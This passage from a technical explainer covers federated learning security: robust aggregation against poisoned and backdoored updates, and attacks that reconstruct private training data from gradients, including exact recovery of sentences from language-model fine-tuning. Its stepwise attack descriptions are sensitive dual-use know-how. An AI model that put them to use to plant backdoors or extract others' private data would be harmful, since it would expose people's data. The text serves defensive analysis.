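Each additional attacker would lower the average further, to 0.01 with three attackers among the ten factories and to −0.02 with four. Clipping doesn't require honest clients to send similar updates, but it shrinks any honest update that exceeds the limit.

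To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two. For the ten factories this gives 0.1. As long as fewer than half the clients are malicious, the median lies within the range of the honest values.

The trimmed mean discards a share β of the values at each end and averages the rest. With *n* clients, the result is

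(1 / ((1 − 2β)n)) · Σ (remaining values)

With β = 0.1, the server drops −5.9 and one of the 0.1s, and the other eight values average 0.1. The server has to cut at least as many values from each end as there are attackers. If three factories sent −5.9 and the server still cut only one value from each end, two harmful values would remain and the average would be −1.4.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how much damage can get past these two rules. For the trimmed mean and a well-behaved class of error functions, the error in the learned parameters is of the order of

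α/√r + 1/√(rn)

where α is the malicious share of clients and *r* is the number of recordings each client has. With ten factories, 100 recordings each and one attacker, the terms are 0.01 and about 0.03. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the attacker adds less error than the shortage of data does, and no other rule could do better.

That proof assumes that all honest recordings come from the same distribution, so the factories' recordings differ only by chance. It also assumes a limit on how lopsided the gradients can be. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that without this second assumption, the error of both rules can grow with the square root of the number of parameters. For the vibration model's 300,000 parameters, the error could be about 548 times the best achievable, again ignoring constants.

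### Krum

Krum compares whole updates and selects a single one. The server gives each client *i* the score

s(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

The sum covers only the *n − f − 2* updates closest to Δᵢ, where *f* is the largest number of attackers the server expects. Krum returns the update with the lowest score. With ten factories and *f* = 1, each score is the sum of seven squared distances. An honest factory scores 0 and the attacker scores 7 × 6² = 252, so Krum returns the honest update, 0.1.

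Ignoring distant updates prevents attackers from working as a pair. Suppose the server instead chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, and two of ten factories were attackers, sending −5.3 and −0.5. If the eight honest factories all sent 0.1, the average of the ten updates would be −0.5. An update equal to the average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server would choose the second attacker's. Krum with *f* = 2 counts only the six nearest updates, which gives each honest factory a score of 0 and the second attacker 6 × 0.6² = 2.16, so it chooses an honest update.

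Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of attackers and n the number of clients, so it tolerates at most three attackers among ten clients. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues also assumes that honest updates come from the same distribution and contain little noise. With ten clients and one attacker, the typical error in an honest update must be below about 21% of the true gradient's length. The gradient shrinks as training approaches its goal, but the noise from small datasets remains, so the guarantee eventually stops applying.

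Krum also wastes the work of nine factories in every round. Multi-Krum reduces this waste by averaging several of the best-scoring updates.

### Trusted data, clustering and noise

FLTrust gives the server a small set of clean, labelled recordings. In each round the server trains on them to obtain its own update Δ₀, then scores each client by direction:

Sᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀))

The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and takes a weighted average:

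Δ = Σ Sᵢ · (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖) · Δᵢ / Σ Sᵢ

If the server's own update is 0.1, the attacker's −5.9 scores 0 and the result is 0.1. FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, but the server's recordings have to resemble the clients'. An honest factory's update scores half as much at 60 degrees to the server's as it would if it pointed the same way, and at 90 degrees it scores 0. The supplier would also have to collect and guard some data centrally, which federated learning was supposed to avoid.

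FLAME combines several methods. It groups updates by direction, keeps the main group and clips those updates to the median length. It then averages them and adds random noise in proportion to that length, to blur whatever remains of a backdoor. The noise has a standard deviation of

σ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · median length

where smaller values of the constants ε and δ mean more noise. In the example, −5.9 points the other way from the rest, so FLAME discards it and returns 0.1 plus noise.

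All these rules need to examine individual updates. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that such rules usually assume access to raw or lightly processed updates, which encryption may prevent.

### When honest factories look like attackers

Now suppose two of the nine honest factories have unusual pumps and send 0.9, while the other seven still send 0.1. The average of the honest updates is 0.28.

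The table applies each rule to both cases. The attacker always sends −5.9, and FLTrust's own update is again 0.1. The assumptions come mainly from *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reviews and benchmarks 17 defences.

| Rule | Malicious clients it tolerates | Honest data it is meant for | All nine honest factories send 0.1 | Two of the nine send 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None | Any | −0.50 | −0.34 |
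| Clipping at 0.2 | Fewer than half | Even or uneven | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Median | Fewer than half | Even | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean, one value cut from each end | Fewer than half, and no more than the number cut from each end | Even | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Krum, *f* = 1 | Fewer than (n − 2)/2 | Even | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| FLTrust | No fixed limit | Similar to the server's data | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| FLAME | Fewer than half | Even or uneven | 0.10 plus noise | 0.10 plus noise |

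Every rule that limits the attacker's influence also limits the influence of the two unusual factories. The median and Krum ignore their updates. Clipping reduces each 0.9 to 0.2, and FLTrust and FLAME reduce it to 0.1. The trimmed mean keeps one of the two values only because the server cut one value from each end. If it had cut two to be safer, the result would again be 0.10. Collecting more recordings wouldn't help, because the two factories would still be outnumbered. The finished model might therefore misclassify their pumps.

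The supplier could compare the two unusual factories only with each other. But if one of them were malicious, the server could not use a majority to identify it. An attacker can also make the imbalance worse by submitting an exact copy of an ordinary factory's update, because no filter can distinguish the copy from an honest update.

Filtering can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging reached 82.0% accuracy, the trimmed mean 81.2% and FLTrust 80.6%, but Krum reached only 73.5% and the median 62.1%.

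Attacks usually do more harm when data is uneven across clients. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) reports that severely uneven data can substantially reduce the accuracy of models protected by robust aggregation. It also cites a study in which some backdoors became less effective as clients' data differed more, but warns against treating uneven data as a defence.

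### The 2025 benchmark

Raj P V and colleagues observe that studies of these defences are hard to compare because they use different datasets, attack settings and ways of dividing data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore tested 15 attacks against 17 defences under the same conditions. Eight of the attacks manipulate updates, using methods that range from random noise to changes calculated to evade a filter. The other seven corrupt training data, sometimes along with the updates, and most of them plant backdoors.

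The researchers used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. They tried two training methods on both even and uneven data, in 2,040 combinations overall. The accuracy columns below are averages over the eight update attacks on MNIST, with clients training for one step per round. The last two columns show how often the seven data attacks succeeded, averaged over both training methods and both kinds of data.

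| Rule | Accuracy, even data | Accuracy, uneven data | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 82.6% | 61.8% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
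| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

FLTrust was the most accurate defence against update attacks overall, averaging 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10. DnC came second, averaging 83.3% and 69.8%. It finds the direction in which updates vary most and drops those that lie furthest along it. FLTrust had a considerable advantage because its server held clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. A supplier would find it hard to get such data for pumps it had never seen.

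In the benchmark, FLAME was the best all-round defence against data attacks. Krum let even fewer of them succeed on CIFAR-10, but it could also lower accuracy. With uneven data and one step per round, its accuracy under these attacks was 44.6%, compared with 55.0% for plain averaging.

Uneven data weakened every defence against update attacks. In the table, the trimmed mean and Krum were worse than no defence on uneven data. FLAME lost 39 points, even though the benchmark lists it as designed for uneven data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defences exist for such data.

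Norm clipping barely hindered the data attacks, although Shejwalkar and colleagues found limiting the size of updates highly effective. The two results are compatible because the earlier study considered untargeted attacks by at most 0.1% of clients, whereas the benchmark's attackers were far more numerous and mostly tried to plant backdoors. In a separate test, the researchers increased the malicious share of clients from 10% to 48%. Under update attacks, Krum's accuracy fell by about 35% and FLAME's by about 20%, but FLTrust and DnC lost only about 1%.

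Some defences also need a powerful server. Most of the statistical rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, which is manageable because averaging is quick. DeepSight, which examines each model's structure and outputs, took about 1.7 million times as long as averaging.

### Two defences from 2026

An attacker who knows the server's rule can design an update to pass it. *FoggyTrust* (2026) describes earlier attacks, tailored to Krum and the trimmed mean, that severely reduced accuracy. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) presents a newer attack that requires several clients and knowledge of the rule. It attributes the vulnerability to the assumptions that aggregation rules make about how clients behave. A new defence should therefore be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence.

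Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, tries to avoid punishing honest differences. The server calculates each update's squared distance *eᵢ* from the coordinate-wise median, then converts it into a weight:

zᵢ = (eᵢ − median(e)) / s

γᵢ = exp(−β · max(0, zᵢ − 3))

Here *s* measures the spread of the distances and is at least half their median, and β controls how sharply the weight falls. An update therefore keeps its full weight if its squared distance is no more than 2.5 times the median. When every update keeps its full weight, FedTether is the same as plain averaging.

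The two unusual factories wouldn't benefit in the worked example. Seven of the ten updates are identical, so the median distance is practically zero and the rule discards both factories' updates of 0.9 along with the −5.9. Updates from real factories would differ more, which would widen the tolerance.

Al-Masri tested the method on CIFAR-10, with the data divided unevenly among ten clients, three of them malicious. The stealthy attack in the table hides small changes within the normal variation among clients' updates.

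| Rule | Stealthy attack | Reversed updates | Large random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

FedTether came first or close to first in every column. However, under the stealthy attack it only matched plain averaging, so it avoided the harm that other filters cause but gave no protection. None of the three attacks was adaptive. Al-Masri argues that a lone attacker who stays within the tolerance can do only limited harm, but leaves to future work the case of colluding attackers, who could move the median.

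EnCAgg starts from a few clients that the server knows to be honest. The supplier could run two test pumps of its own for this purpose. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It reduces every update to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the updates vary most.
2. It measures the distance between two of the trusted clients and uses it to decide which updates are close enough to form a group.
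3. It keeps the group that contains the trusted clients or lies nearest to them, and removes members too far from any trusted client.
4. It generates artificial points around the group's edge, so that isolated honest updates can connect to it, and groups everything again.
5. It averages the real updates in the final group.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested three existing attacks, with up to 10% or 60% of clients malicious. At 60%, EnCAgg kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 80% under all three attacks. FLTrust's accuracy was 79.4% under one attack, but only about 19–20% under the other two.

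They also tried an adaptive attack in which the attacker knew the rule and the honest updates. The attacker hid the harmful change in directions that the two numbers don't capture. A model with 300,000 parameters has 299,998 such directions. EnCAgg was still 97.5% accurate with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% accurate with 60%, compared with 95.5% and 73.1% for plain averaging.

That is encouraging but limited evidence. The dataset for these results isn't named, but it is presumably MNIST, the easiest of the three tested, because the paper's models never exceeded 82.1% on CIFAR-10. The evidence also comes from a single adaptive attack, devised by the defence's own designers. EnCAgg depends heavily on its trusted clients. An attacker who compromised one of the supplier's test pumps could influence which updates the server accepts, and trusted pumps that differed from everyone else's would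 make the server reject updates from honest factories.

### When an edge server averages first

In a layered network, an edge server combines the updates of nearby devices and sends only the result to the central server. This reduces traffic but can hide a malicious device. Suppose ten factories each have ten machines that train locally, and one machine sends −5.9 while the other 99 send 0.1. The average for that machine's factory is −0.5, so the central server receives nine values of 0.1 and one of −0.5.

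If the supplier clips the factories' averages at 0.2, the result is 0.07, the same as when the attacker was one of only ten clients. Clipping all 100 machines' updates individually would give 0.097. Averaging within each factory first therefore makes the attacker's effect ten times as large. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden could send −0.4 instead, which would lower the factory's average only to 0.05.

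The median is also weaker after averaging. An attacker with one machine in each of five factories can make half of the ten averages harmful. The median is then halfway between an honest value and a harmful one, so the attacker can move it as far as they like, even though 95 of the 100 machines are honest. If each edge server also took a median, the attacker would need 25 machines, five in each of five factories, compared with 50 for a single median over all 100 machines.

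Harmful updates are also easier to spot at the edge, because machines in one factory are often more alike than machines in different factories. If one of a factory's ten machines sends a harmful update, the edge server can exclude that machine alone. The central server receives only the factory's average, so it would have to reject the whole average and lose nine honest contributions. But an attacker who takes over the edge server can replace the combined update of all ten machines.

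### What a certified bound covers

Most defences have only passed tests against known attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit. CRFL, one of the 17 defences in the benchmark, provides such a proof for backdoors. During training, the server limits the size of the shared model's parameters and adds noise to them. Afterwards, it creates many noisy copies of the finished model and takes a majority vote of their predictions. This resembles certified smoothing against evasion, but adds noise to the parameters instead of the input.

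For a single input, the certificate guarantees that the model would give the same answer without the attack, provided the attackers' total influence stays below a calculated limit. Attackers may exceed that limit by controlling more clients or scaling up their updates. A guaranteed answer may still be wrong, because a model trained without an attack can make mistakes.

CRFL did badly in the benchmark. On MNIST, the data attacks succeeded 76.0% of the time, almost as often as under plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded 63.4% of the time, compared with 57.9% under plain averaging, and accuracy was about 10 points lower. The proof still holds, since strong attacks can exceed its limit, but these results suggest that the limit is too low to be much use against them.

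The supplier can also obtain a certificate by training several separate models on different groups of clients and taking a majority vote. Suppose it trains five models, each on two factories, and four of them classify a vibration as "faulty". One malicious factory can corrupt only one model, so "faulty" would still win by at least three to two. Two malicious factories in different groups could reverse the result. Each model would also learn from only a fifth of the data, and five copies of the 300-kilobyte model would need 1.5 megabytes, too much for the smallest boards.

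### Does a blockchain help?

Some researchers propose recording updates on a blockchain, a list of records that many participants copy and extend together. Each block contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old record breaks every later link. If a factory signs a harmful update of −5.9 and the participants add it to the chain, nobody can later change it to 0.1 unnoticed, but keeping an authentic record of the update doesn't make it less harmful.

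The blockchain proposals add other checks. *PIRATE* (2019), a blockchain framework for machine learning in 5G networks, treats protection against harmful gradients as a separate problem and discusses rules such as Krum. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) makes model evaluation part of how participants agree on the next block. In its tests, plain averaging still deteriorated when attackers flipped labels, while most robust rules held up. The system often discarded models with a backdoor because they scored worse in the evaluation. The protection therefore came from testing models and filtering updates, which a server can do without a blockchain. A backdoor that doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy could still pass such an evaluation.

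After an attack, a permanent record can still show which factory sent an update and when, so the supplier could enforce a contract or choose an earlier model from which to retrain. To provide this record, the factories could sign their updates and the supplier could keep an ordinary log. A blockchain is worth considering if the factories don't trust the supplier to keep the log honestly. It would be better to record only hashes of the updates on the blockchain, because every participant would have to store a copy, and ten factories sending 1.2 megabytes in each of 20 rounds produce 240 megabytes of updates.

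## Can private data be reconstructed from model updates?

A server that filters out harmful updates has to examine each one, and an update can reveal the recordings used to compute it. Gradient inversion means reconstructing training data from gradients or updates. In the simplest case, it takes one division per input value.

### Recovering an input by division

Suppose a factory trains the vibration model on one recording with two input values, x₁ and x₂. A neuron in the first layer multiplies them by its weights and adds a bias *b*, a parameter that stays the same for every input:

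u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Raising w₁ slightly changes *u* by x₁ times as much, while raising *b* changes *u* by the same amount. The gradients are therefore

∂L/∂w₁ = x₁ · ∂L/∂u

∂L/∂w₂ = x₂ · ∂L/∂u

∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂u

If the factory sends 0.1 and 0.04 for the weights and 0.2 for the bias, the server calculates 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 and 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. These are the exact vibration strengths the model received at two frequencies.

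The server doesn't need the label or the step size η. After one training step, the update is the gradient multiplied by −η, which cancels in the division. *Recover User’s Private Training Image Data by Gradient in Federated Learning* credits Phong and colleagues with first showing this in 2017. The division fails if the neuron's gradient is zero. In the common ReLU design, this happens when a neuron outputs zero instead of a negative value, but other neurons in the layer usually respond to the recording.

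### How a batch hides its members

Clients usually average the gradient over a batch of recordings, so the division returns a mixture:

o = Σ αⱼxⱼ, with αⱼ = gⱼ / Σ gₖ

Here gⱼ is the bias gradient that recording *j* would produce alone. Suppose the factory adds a stronger recording with inputs 0.9 and 0.6 and a bias gradient of 0.6. The weak recording then has a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and the strong one 0.75. The server gets 0.8 and 0.5, which match neither recording. If the strong recording's bias gradient were −0.1, the weights would be 2 and −1, and the server would get 0.1 and an impossible vibration strength of −0.2.

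Each neuron mixes the recordings in different proportions and leaves out those that don't activate it. An attacker can try to separate the recordings by comparing these mixtures.

### What a malicious server can do

A server that tampers with the model can make the mixtures much easier to separate. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that gives several first-layer neurons the same weights but different biases, so each responds above a different threshold.

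Suppose one neuron responds when the first input exceeds 0.4 and another when it exceeds 0.7. The table shows their gradients, assuming each recording produces the same error signal at both neurons. It omits the averaging, which cancels in the division.

| Neuron | Recordings that activate it | Weight gradients | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.4 | Weak and strong | 0.64 and 0.40 | 0.8 |
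| Threshold 0.7 | Strong only | 0.54 and 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Difference | Weak only | 0.10 and 0.04 | 0.2 |

Dividing the numbers in the last row gives 0.5 and 0.2 again.

The right thresholds aren't known in advance, so the server searches for them over several rounds. An earlier method kept halving the gaps between thresholds until they reached a preset width, and gave wrong answers when two records were closer than that. Diana and colleagues add an algebraic test that shows whether a gap contains exactly one record. If it does, the reconstruction is known to be correct and the server can stop searching that gap.

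Such a test is especially useful for tabular data, meaning rows of numbers such as incomes or vibration strengths. A person can usually see whether a reconstructed photograph makes sense, but can't judge a row of numbers that way. This difficulty helped make tabular data seem less vulnerable. Diana and colleagues report recovering exact records, including the values the model was learning to predict, from large batches.

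The attack assumes that clients accept the server's parameters without checking them and return one gradient calculated on all their data. A factory could check each new model for neurons with identical weights. It could also test the model on its own recordings, since a model built to extract data would probably classify vibrations badly.

### Matching the gradient by trial and error

An honest-but-curious server leaves the model alone and searches for data that would explain the update. Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, summarise the general method:

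1. The attacker starts with a random input and a guessed label.
2. The attacker calculates the gradient *g′* that this pair would produce in the current model.
3. The attacker compares it with the observed gradient *g*, using either the squared distance ‖g′ − g‖² or 1 − cos(g′, g).
4. The attacker changes the input and label slightly to bring the gradients closer together, and repeats the process.

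When reconstructing photographs, the attacker usually also penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, because real pictures are mostly smooth. Text is harder to reconstruct because the attacker can't change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel's brightness.

The attacker can often work out the labels first. For a single recording, the last layer's bias gradient for each class is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the model gives a worn bearing a 30% probability of "faulty" and 70% of "normal", the gradients are −0.7 for "faulty" and 0.7 for "normal", and the negative sign shows that "faulty" is the correct label.

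A close match between gradients doesn't prove that the reconstruction is right. Perifanis and Pavlidis attacked a client that had trained only the last layer of its model on five sketches. They recovered four of the five labels with a simple rule, and all five with a second rule that worked only within a narrow range of settings. Their reconstructed sketches produced almost the same update as the originals but showed a standard triangle or square instead of the client's unusual drawings. Measured pixel by pixel, the reconstructions were further from the originals than a blank picture was. The last layer receives only a summary of each picture, and many different drawings have nearly the same summary.

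Averaging also protected the labels in that study. From the combined update of five or ten clients, the server got 75% of the labels right, less than the 80% it would have got by assuming all classes were equally common. But a factory that sends its update to the server uncombined doesn't have this protection, and its labels may be what a competitor most wants to know, because they show how many of its machines are failing.

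### Do more local steps help?

Clients usually take many training steps before they report to the server. Their update is then −η times the sum of the gradients from those steps, where η is the learning rate and each gradient is calculated at a slightly different model. The server has only the starting and final models, so an attack that treats the update as a single gradient fits it poorly.

In *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026) estimate the missing models using an adjustable curve between the two known ones. They calculate the guessed pictures' gradient at seven points along the curve and match a weighted average of these gradients to the update. The table gives the quality of the reconstructed pictures in decibels, where 10 more decibels means a tenth of the squared error.

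| Pictures | Local steps | Single-step attack | Attack along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs) | 100 | 15.0 | 26.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 250 | 12.3 | 23.2 |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 100 | 17.1 | 25.3 |
| FEMNIST | 250 | 13.6 | 24.4 |

Going from 100 to 250 local training steps roughly doubled the squared error on the colour photographs but had much less effect on handwriting. More local training therefore offers little protection in this setting. The evidence comes from networks with only four main layers, and the clients trained repeatedly on the same pictures. Reconstruction also became worse when a batch contained fewer classes, which might make the vibration model harder to attack, since it has only two.

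### How one client can read another's sentences

The attacks described so far all take place at the server. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary participant can also recover private text. In the study, clients fine-tune a language model together by continuing to train an existing model on their own documents.

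The attacker follows the protocol and compares two successive models from the server. If all *c* clients sent one gradient each and the server took a plain average, that average is

G = (θₜ − θₜ₊₁) / η

The attacker then removes its own gradient to get the average for everyone else:

R = (cG − G_own) / (c − 1)

Suppose there are four clients, the learning rate η is 0.1 and one parameter falls from 0.50 to 0.47. The average gradient is 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3. If the attacker's own gradient was 0.6, the other three clients' gradients average (4 × 0.3 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.2.

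This average still mixes all the other clients' sentences. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension. DAGER, the strongest earlier attack on text, breaks down when the number of tokens behind a gradient approaches the hidden dimension. The new attack gets past this limit by removing each sentence it finds:

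1. The attacker lists the tokens that the other clients used. In many models, the table of input tokens has non-zero gradients only for these.
2. The attacker builds possible sentences from the tokens, keeping only the best few beginnings at each step. A token scores well if the gradient suggests that it followed the words so far and the model finds the sentence fluent.
3. The attacker calculates the gradient that each finished sentence would have produced. A sentence passes if nearly the same multiple β of its gradient appears in *R* for at least three of its tokens, including one near the end.
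4. The attacker subtracts β times the gradient of every accepted sentence from the original *R*, then searches what is left. The process stops when a pass finds nothing new.

Shrikanth and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, which have hidden dimensions of 768, 1,024 and 4,096. In one test on Pythia-160M, four clients each contributed 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens, making at most 2,048 tokens, or about 2.7 times the hidden dimension. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly. Seven more passes recovered another 49, for a total of 78%, with no false sentences.

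The paper reports that the attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from gradients with up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. It doesn't name the model behind this figure, but it is probably GPT-J, which had exactly four times as many (16,384 tokens) in one of the main tests. DAGER and two other earlier attacks recovered no sentence exactly in any test. DAGER can't recover a sentence's last token, so this measure gives it no credit for a sentence even if it recovers everything else.

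The attack is quite practical, taking 11 to 19 minutes with 64 sentences on one data-centre graphics processor. It exactly reproduced names and telephone numbers from a collection of Enron e-mails.

### When the attack works

The attack requires clients to fine-tune the whole model, because it uses gradients from the token tables and the first block of layers. A federation that trained only the last layer wouldn't send all of these gradients.

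The attack also assumes that each client computes one gradient from the same starting model. But Shrikanth and colleagues report the same recovery in 20 settings with different learning rates and numbers of local steps. This is surprising because an update made over several steps is not a multiple of one gradient. Perhaps the steps were too small to change the model much.

The full attack works on models with a "parallel-residual" design, in which the two main parts of each block run side by side. In GPT-2 they run one after the other, and a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences, 38 of them correct. GPT-2 also uses one table for both input and output tokens, which makes it harder to tell which tokens the clients used. Shrikanth and colleagues note that shared tables are standard in smaller models for devices. The attack may therefore be weakest on the models that phones are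 most likely to train.

More text also makes recovery harder. The attack on Pythia-160M recovered 41–43% of 512 short sentences, and recovery approached zero in the largest tests. With texts of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong, so the paper's claim of 100% precision doesn't hold for long texts. A round with thousands of phones would probably contain too much text for this attack. A few hospitals fine-tuning a model on small batches would be much closer to the conditions tested.

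Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, would not stop the attack, because the attacker needs only the average of the updates. The attack recovered nothing when the server used the Adam optimiser instead of plain averaging, but Shrikanth and colleagues caution that a version designed for Adam might succeed.

### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference is an attempt to determine only whether a particular record was used in training. Models often give higher confidence scores to records they were trained on. If the vibration model typically gives recordings of worn bearings a score of 0.99 when they were in its training data and 0.85 when they weren't, a score of 0.99 suggests that the recording was used in training. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* explains that a curious server or a client can carry out this attack, and that small, uneven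 datasets increase the risk because models fit their peculiarities more closely.

Whether a record was used in training can be sensitive information even if the attacker already has the record. If hospitals train a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

With wearable sensors, the server can also learn whose data a client holds. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study of federated activity recognition in which the server matched a sample of movement data to the right client with up to 92% accuracy, because people move differently. They call this membership inference, although it identifies the client instead of testing whether the sample was used in training. The result is more serious if there were many clients, since a random guess would be right half the time with two clients but only 1% of the time with a hundred.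 *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026) considers a similar threat to motion sensors in vehicles.

### How clipping and noise hide a client

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one person or client, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. To protect whole clients, a server can do the following in each round:

1. It clips every update to a maximum length *C*, as it might to limit poisoning.
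2. It adds up the clipped updates.
3. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of *zC* to every parameter of the sum, where *z* sets the strength of the protection.
4. It divides by the number of clients and updates the model.

Clipping alone hides very little, because the scaling cancels when the attacker divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 100 of 128 sentences with clipping applied. Clipping is still necessary because it limits how much one client can change the sum, and therefore how much noise is needed to hide that change.

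Noise in the gradients makes the division inaccurate. If noise changes the gradients from 0.1, 0.04 and 0.2 to 0.15, 0.01 and 0.16, dividing the first two by the third gives the attacker 0.94 and 0.06 instead of 0.5 and 0.2. However, every neuron that responds to the recording gives the attacker another noisy estimate, and averaging the estimates removes some of the noise.

In tests by Shrikanth and colleagues, every level of added noise reduced exact recovery to zero. But a little noise may not always be enough. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for a server that sees one client's noisy gradient. DAGER checks whether each possible token fits the gradient almost exactly, so slight noise makes it reject the right ones. TIGER instead looks for the best overall fit across 15 layers. The table uses token overlap to show how much of the 16-token sequences each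 attack recovered from Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters.

| Standard deviation of noise | DAGER, one sequence | TIGER, one sequence | TIGER, eight sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 98.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.00001 | 0% | 97.4% | 83.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 94.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 71.1% | 19.4% |

Storing the gradients as 16-bit numbers, without adding noise, hardly helped either. With four sequences, TIGER's score fell only from 99.1% to 94.5%.

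Kalikman and colleagues describe this as the first successful reconstruction in settings defended by differential privacy, but they report only the amount of noise and give no formal privacy guarantee. Their results also suggest that adding more noise could be a defence with little loss of accuracy. The model's accuracy on a question-answering test barely changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level in the table.

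### What epsilon promises

The formal guarantee compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one record or one client. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one person's or client's data can make any result. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed this limit.

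Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can make the attacker at most this confident:

| ε | Largest change in likelihood, e^ε | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

At ε = 10 the guarantee rules out very little. Real attacks may be much weaker than it allows, because it also covers an attacker who already knows every other record.

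Epsilon also grows during training, because each round reveals a little more about the data. If each of 20 rounds has an ε of 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 2. More careful accounting can give a lower total over many rounds.

### Protecting one recording or a whole client

The same value of ε can give very different protection, depending on how *D* and *D′* differ. Under per-example protection, they differ in one recording. A factory can provide this by clipping each recording's gradient and adding noise before it sends the update. But if ε is 0.1 for one recording, the limit for 100 recordings together rises to 10. The full set may therefore still reveal how hard the factory works its machines, even if the guarantee hides any single recording.

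Per-client protection hides everything a client contributes, but it works well only with many clients. The vibration model has 300,000 parameters, so noise of *C* on each one (*z* = 1) has a total length of about √300,000 × *C* = 548*C*. Ten clipped updates add up to at most 10*C*, so the noise would be at least about 55 times as long. With 10,000 clients, the updates could add up to 10,000*C* if they all pointed the same way, and the noise would be about 5% of that. Some noise cancels out over many rounds, but ten factories could hardly train a useful model this way.

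The protection also depends on who adds the noise. Noise added by the server can protect against Shrikanth and colleagues' curious client, but the server still sees the original updates. Under local differential privacy, each device adds enough noise to protect its own update, so its owner doesn't have to trust the server. If 10,000 devices each add noise of *zC*, the sum contains √10,000 = 100 times as much noise as when the server adds it once.

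### The cost in accuracy

Wang and Su argue that the usual method, adding noise to every parameter, severely reduces accuracy, though they have an interest in making it look bad because they propose an alternative. They add noise only to the fine detail in the 10% of a layer's channels that contribute most to its decisions. The serious drawback is that most of the update leaves the device without noise, so the ε they use to set the noise can't measure the privacy of the whole update.

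No value of ε is generally accepted. *Exploring the Relationship Between Privacy and Utility in Mobile Health* cites an earlier finding that the best choices in the literature differ by orders of magnitude across applications. A developer has to train models at several noise levels and compare their accuracy. Choosing among them is partly a judgement about how much harm a leak would cause.

### Settings in Google's keyboard

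Google has published its privacy settings for Gboard. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that in February 2022 Google deployed its first production model with a formal privacy guarantee, a Spanish next-word model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe more than twenty such models. Training them first on public data helped to preserve accuracy. By then, all of Gboard's neural next-word models had a guarantee, and Google required one for future launches of neural language models.

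Both papers use a measure called ρ, which is easier to add up over many rounds than ε. A standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

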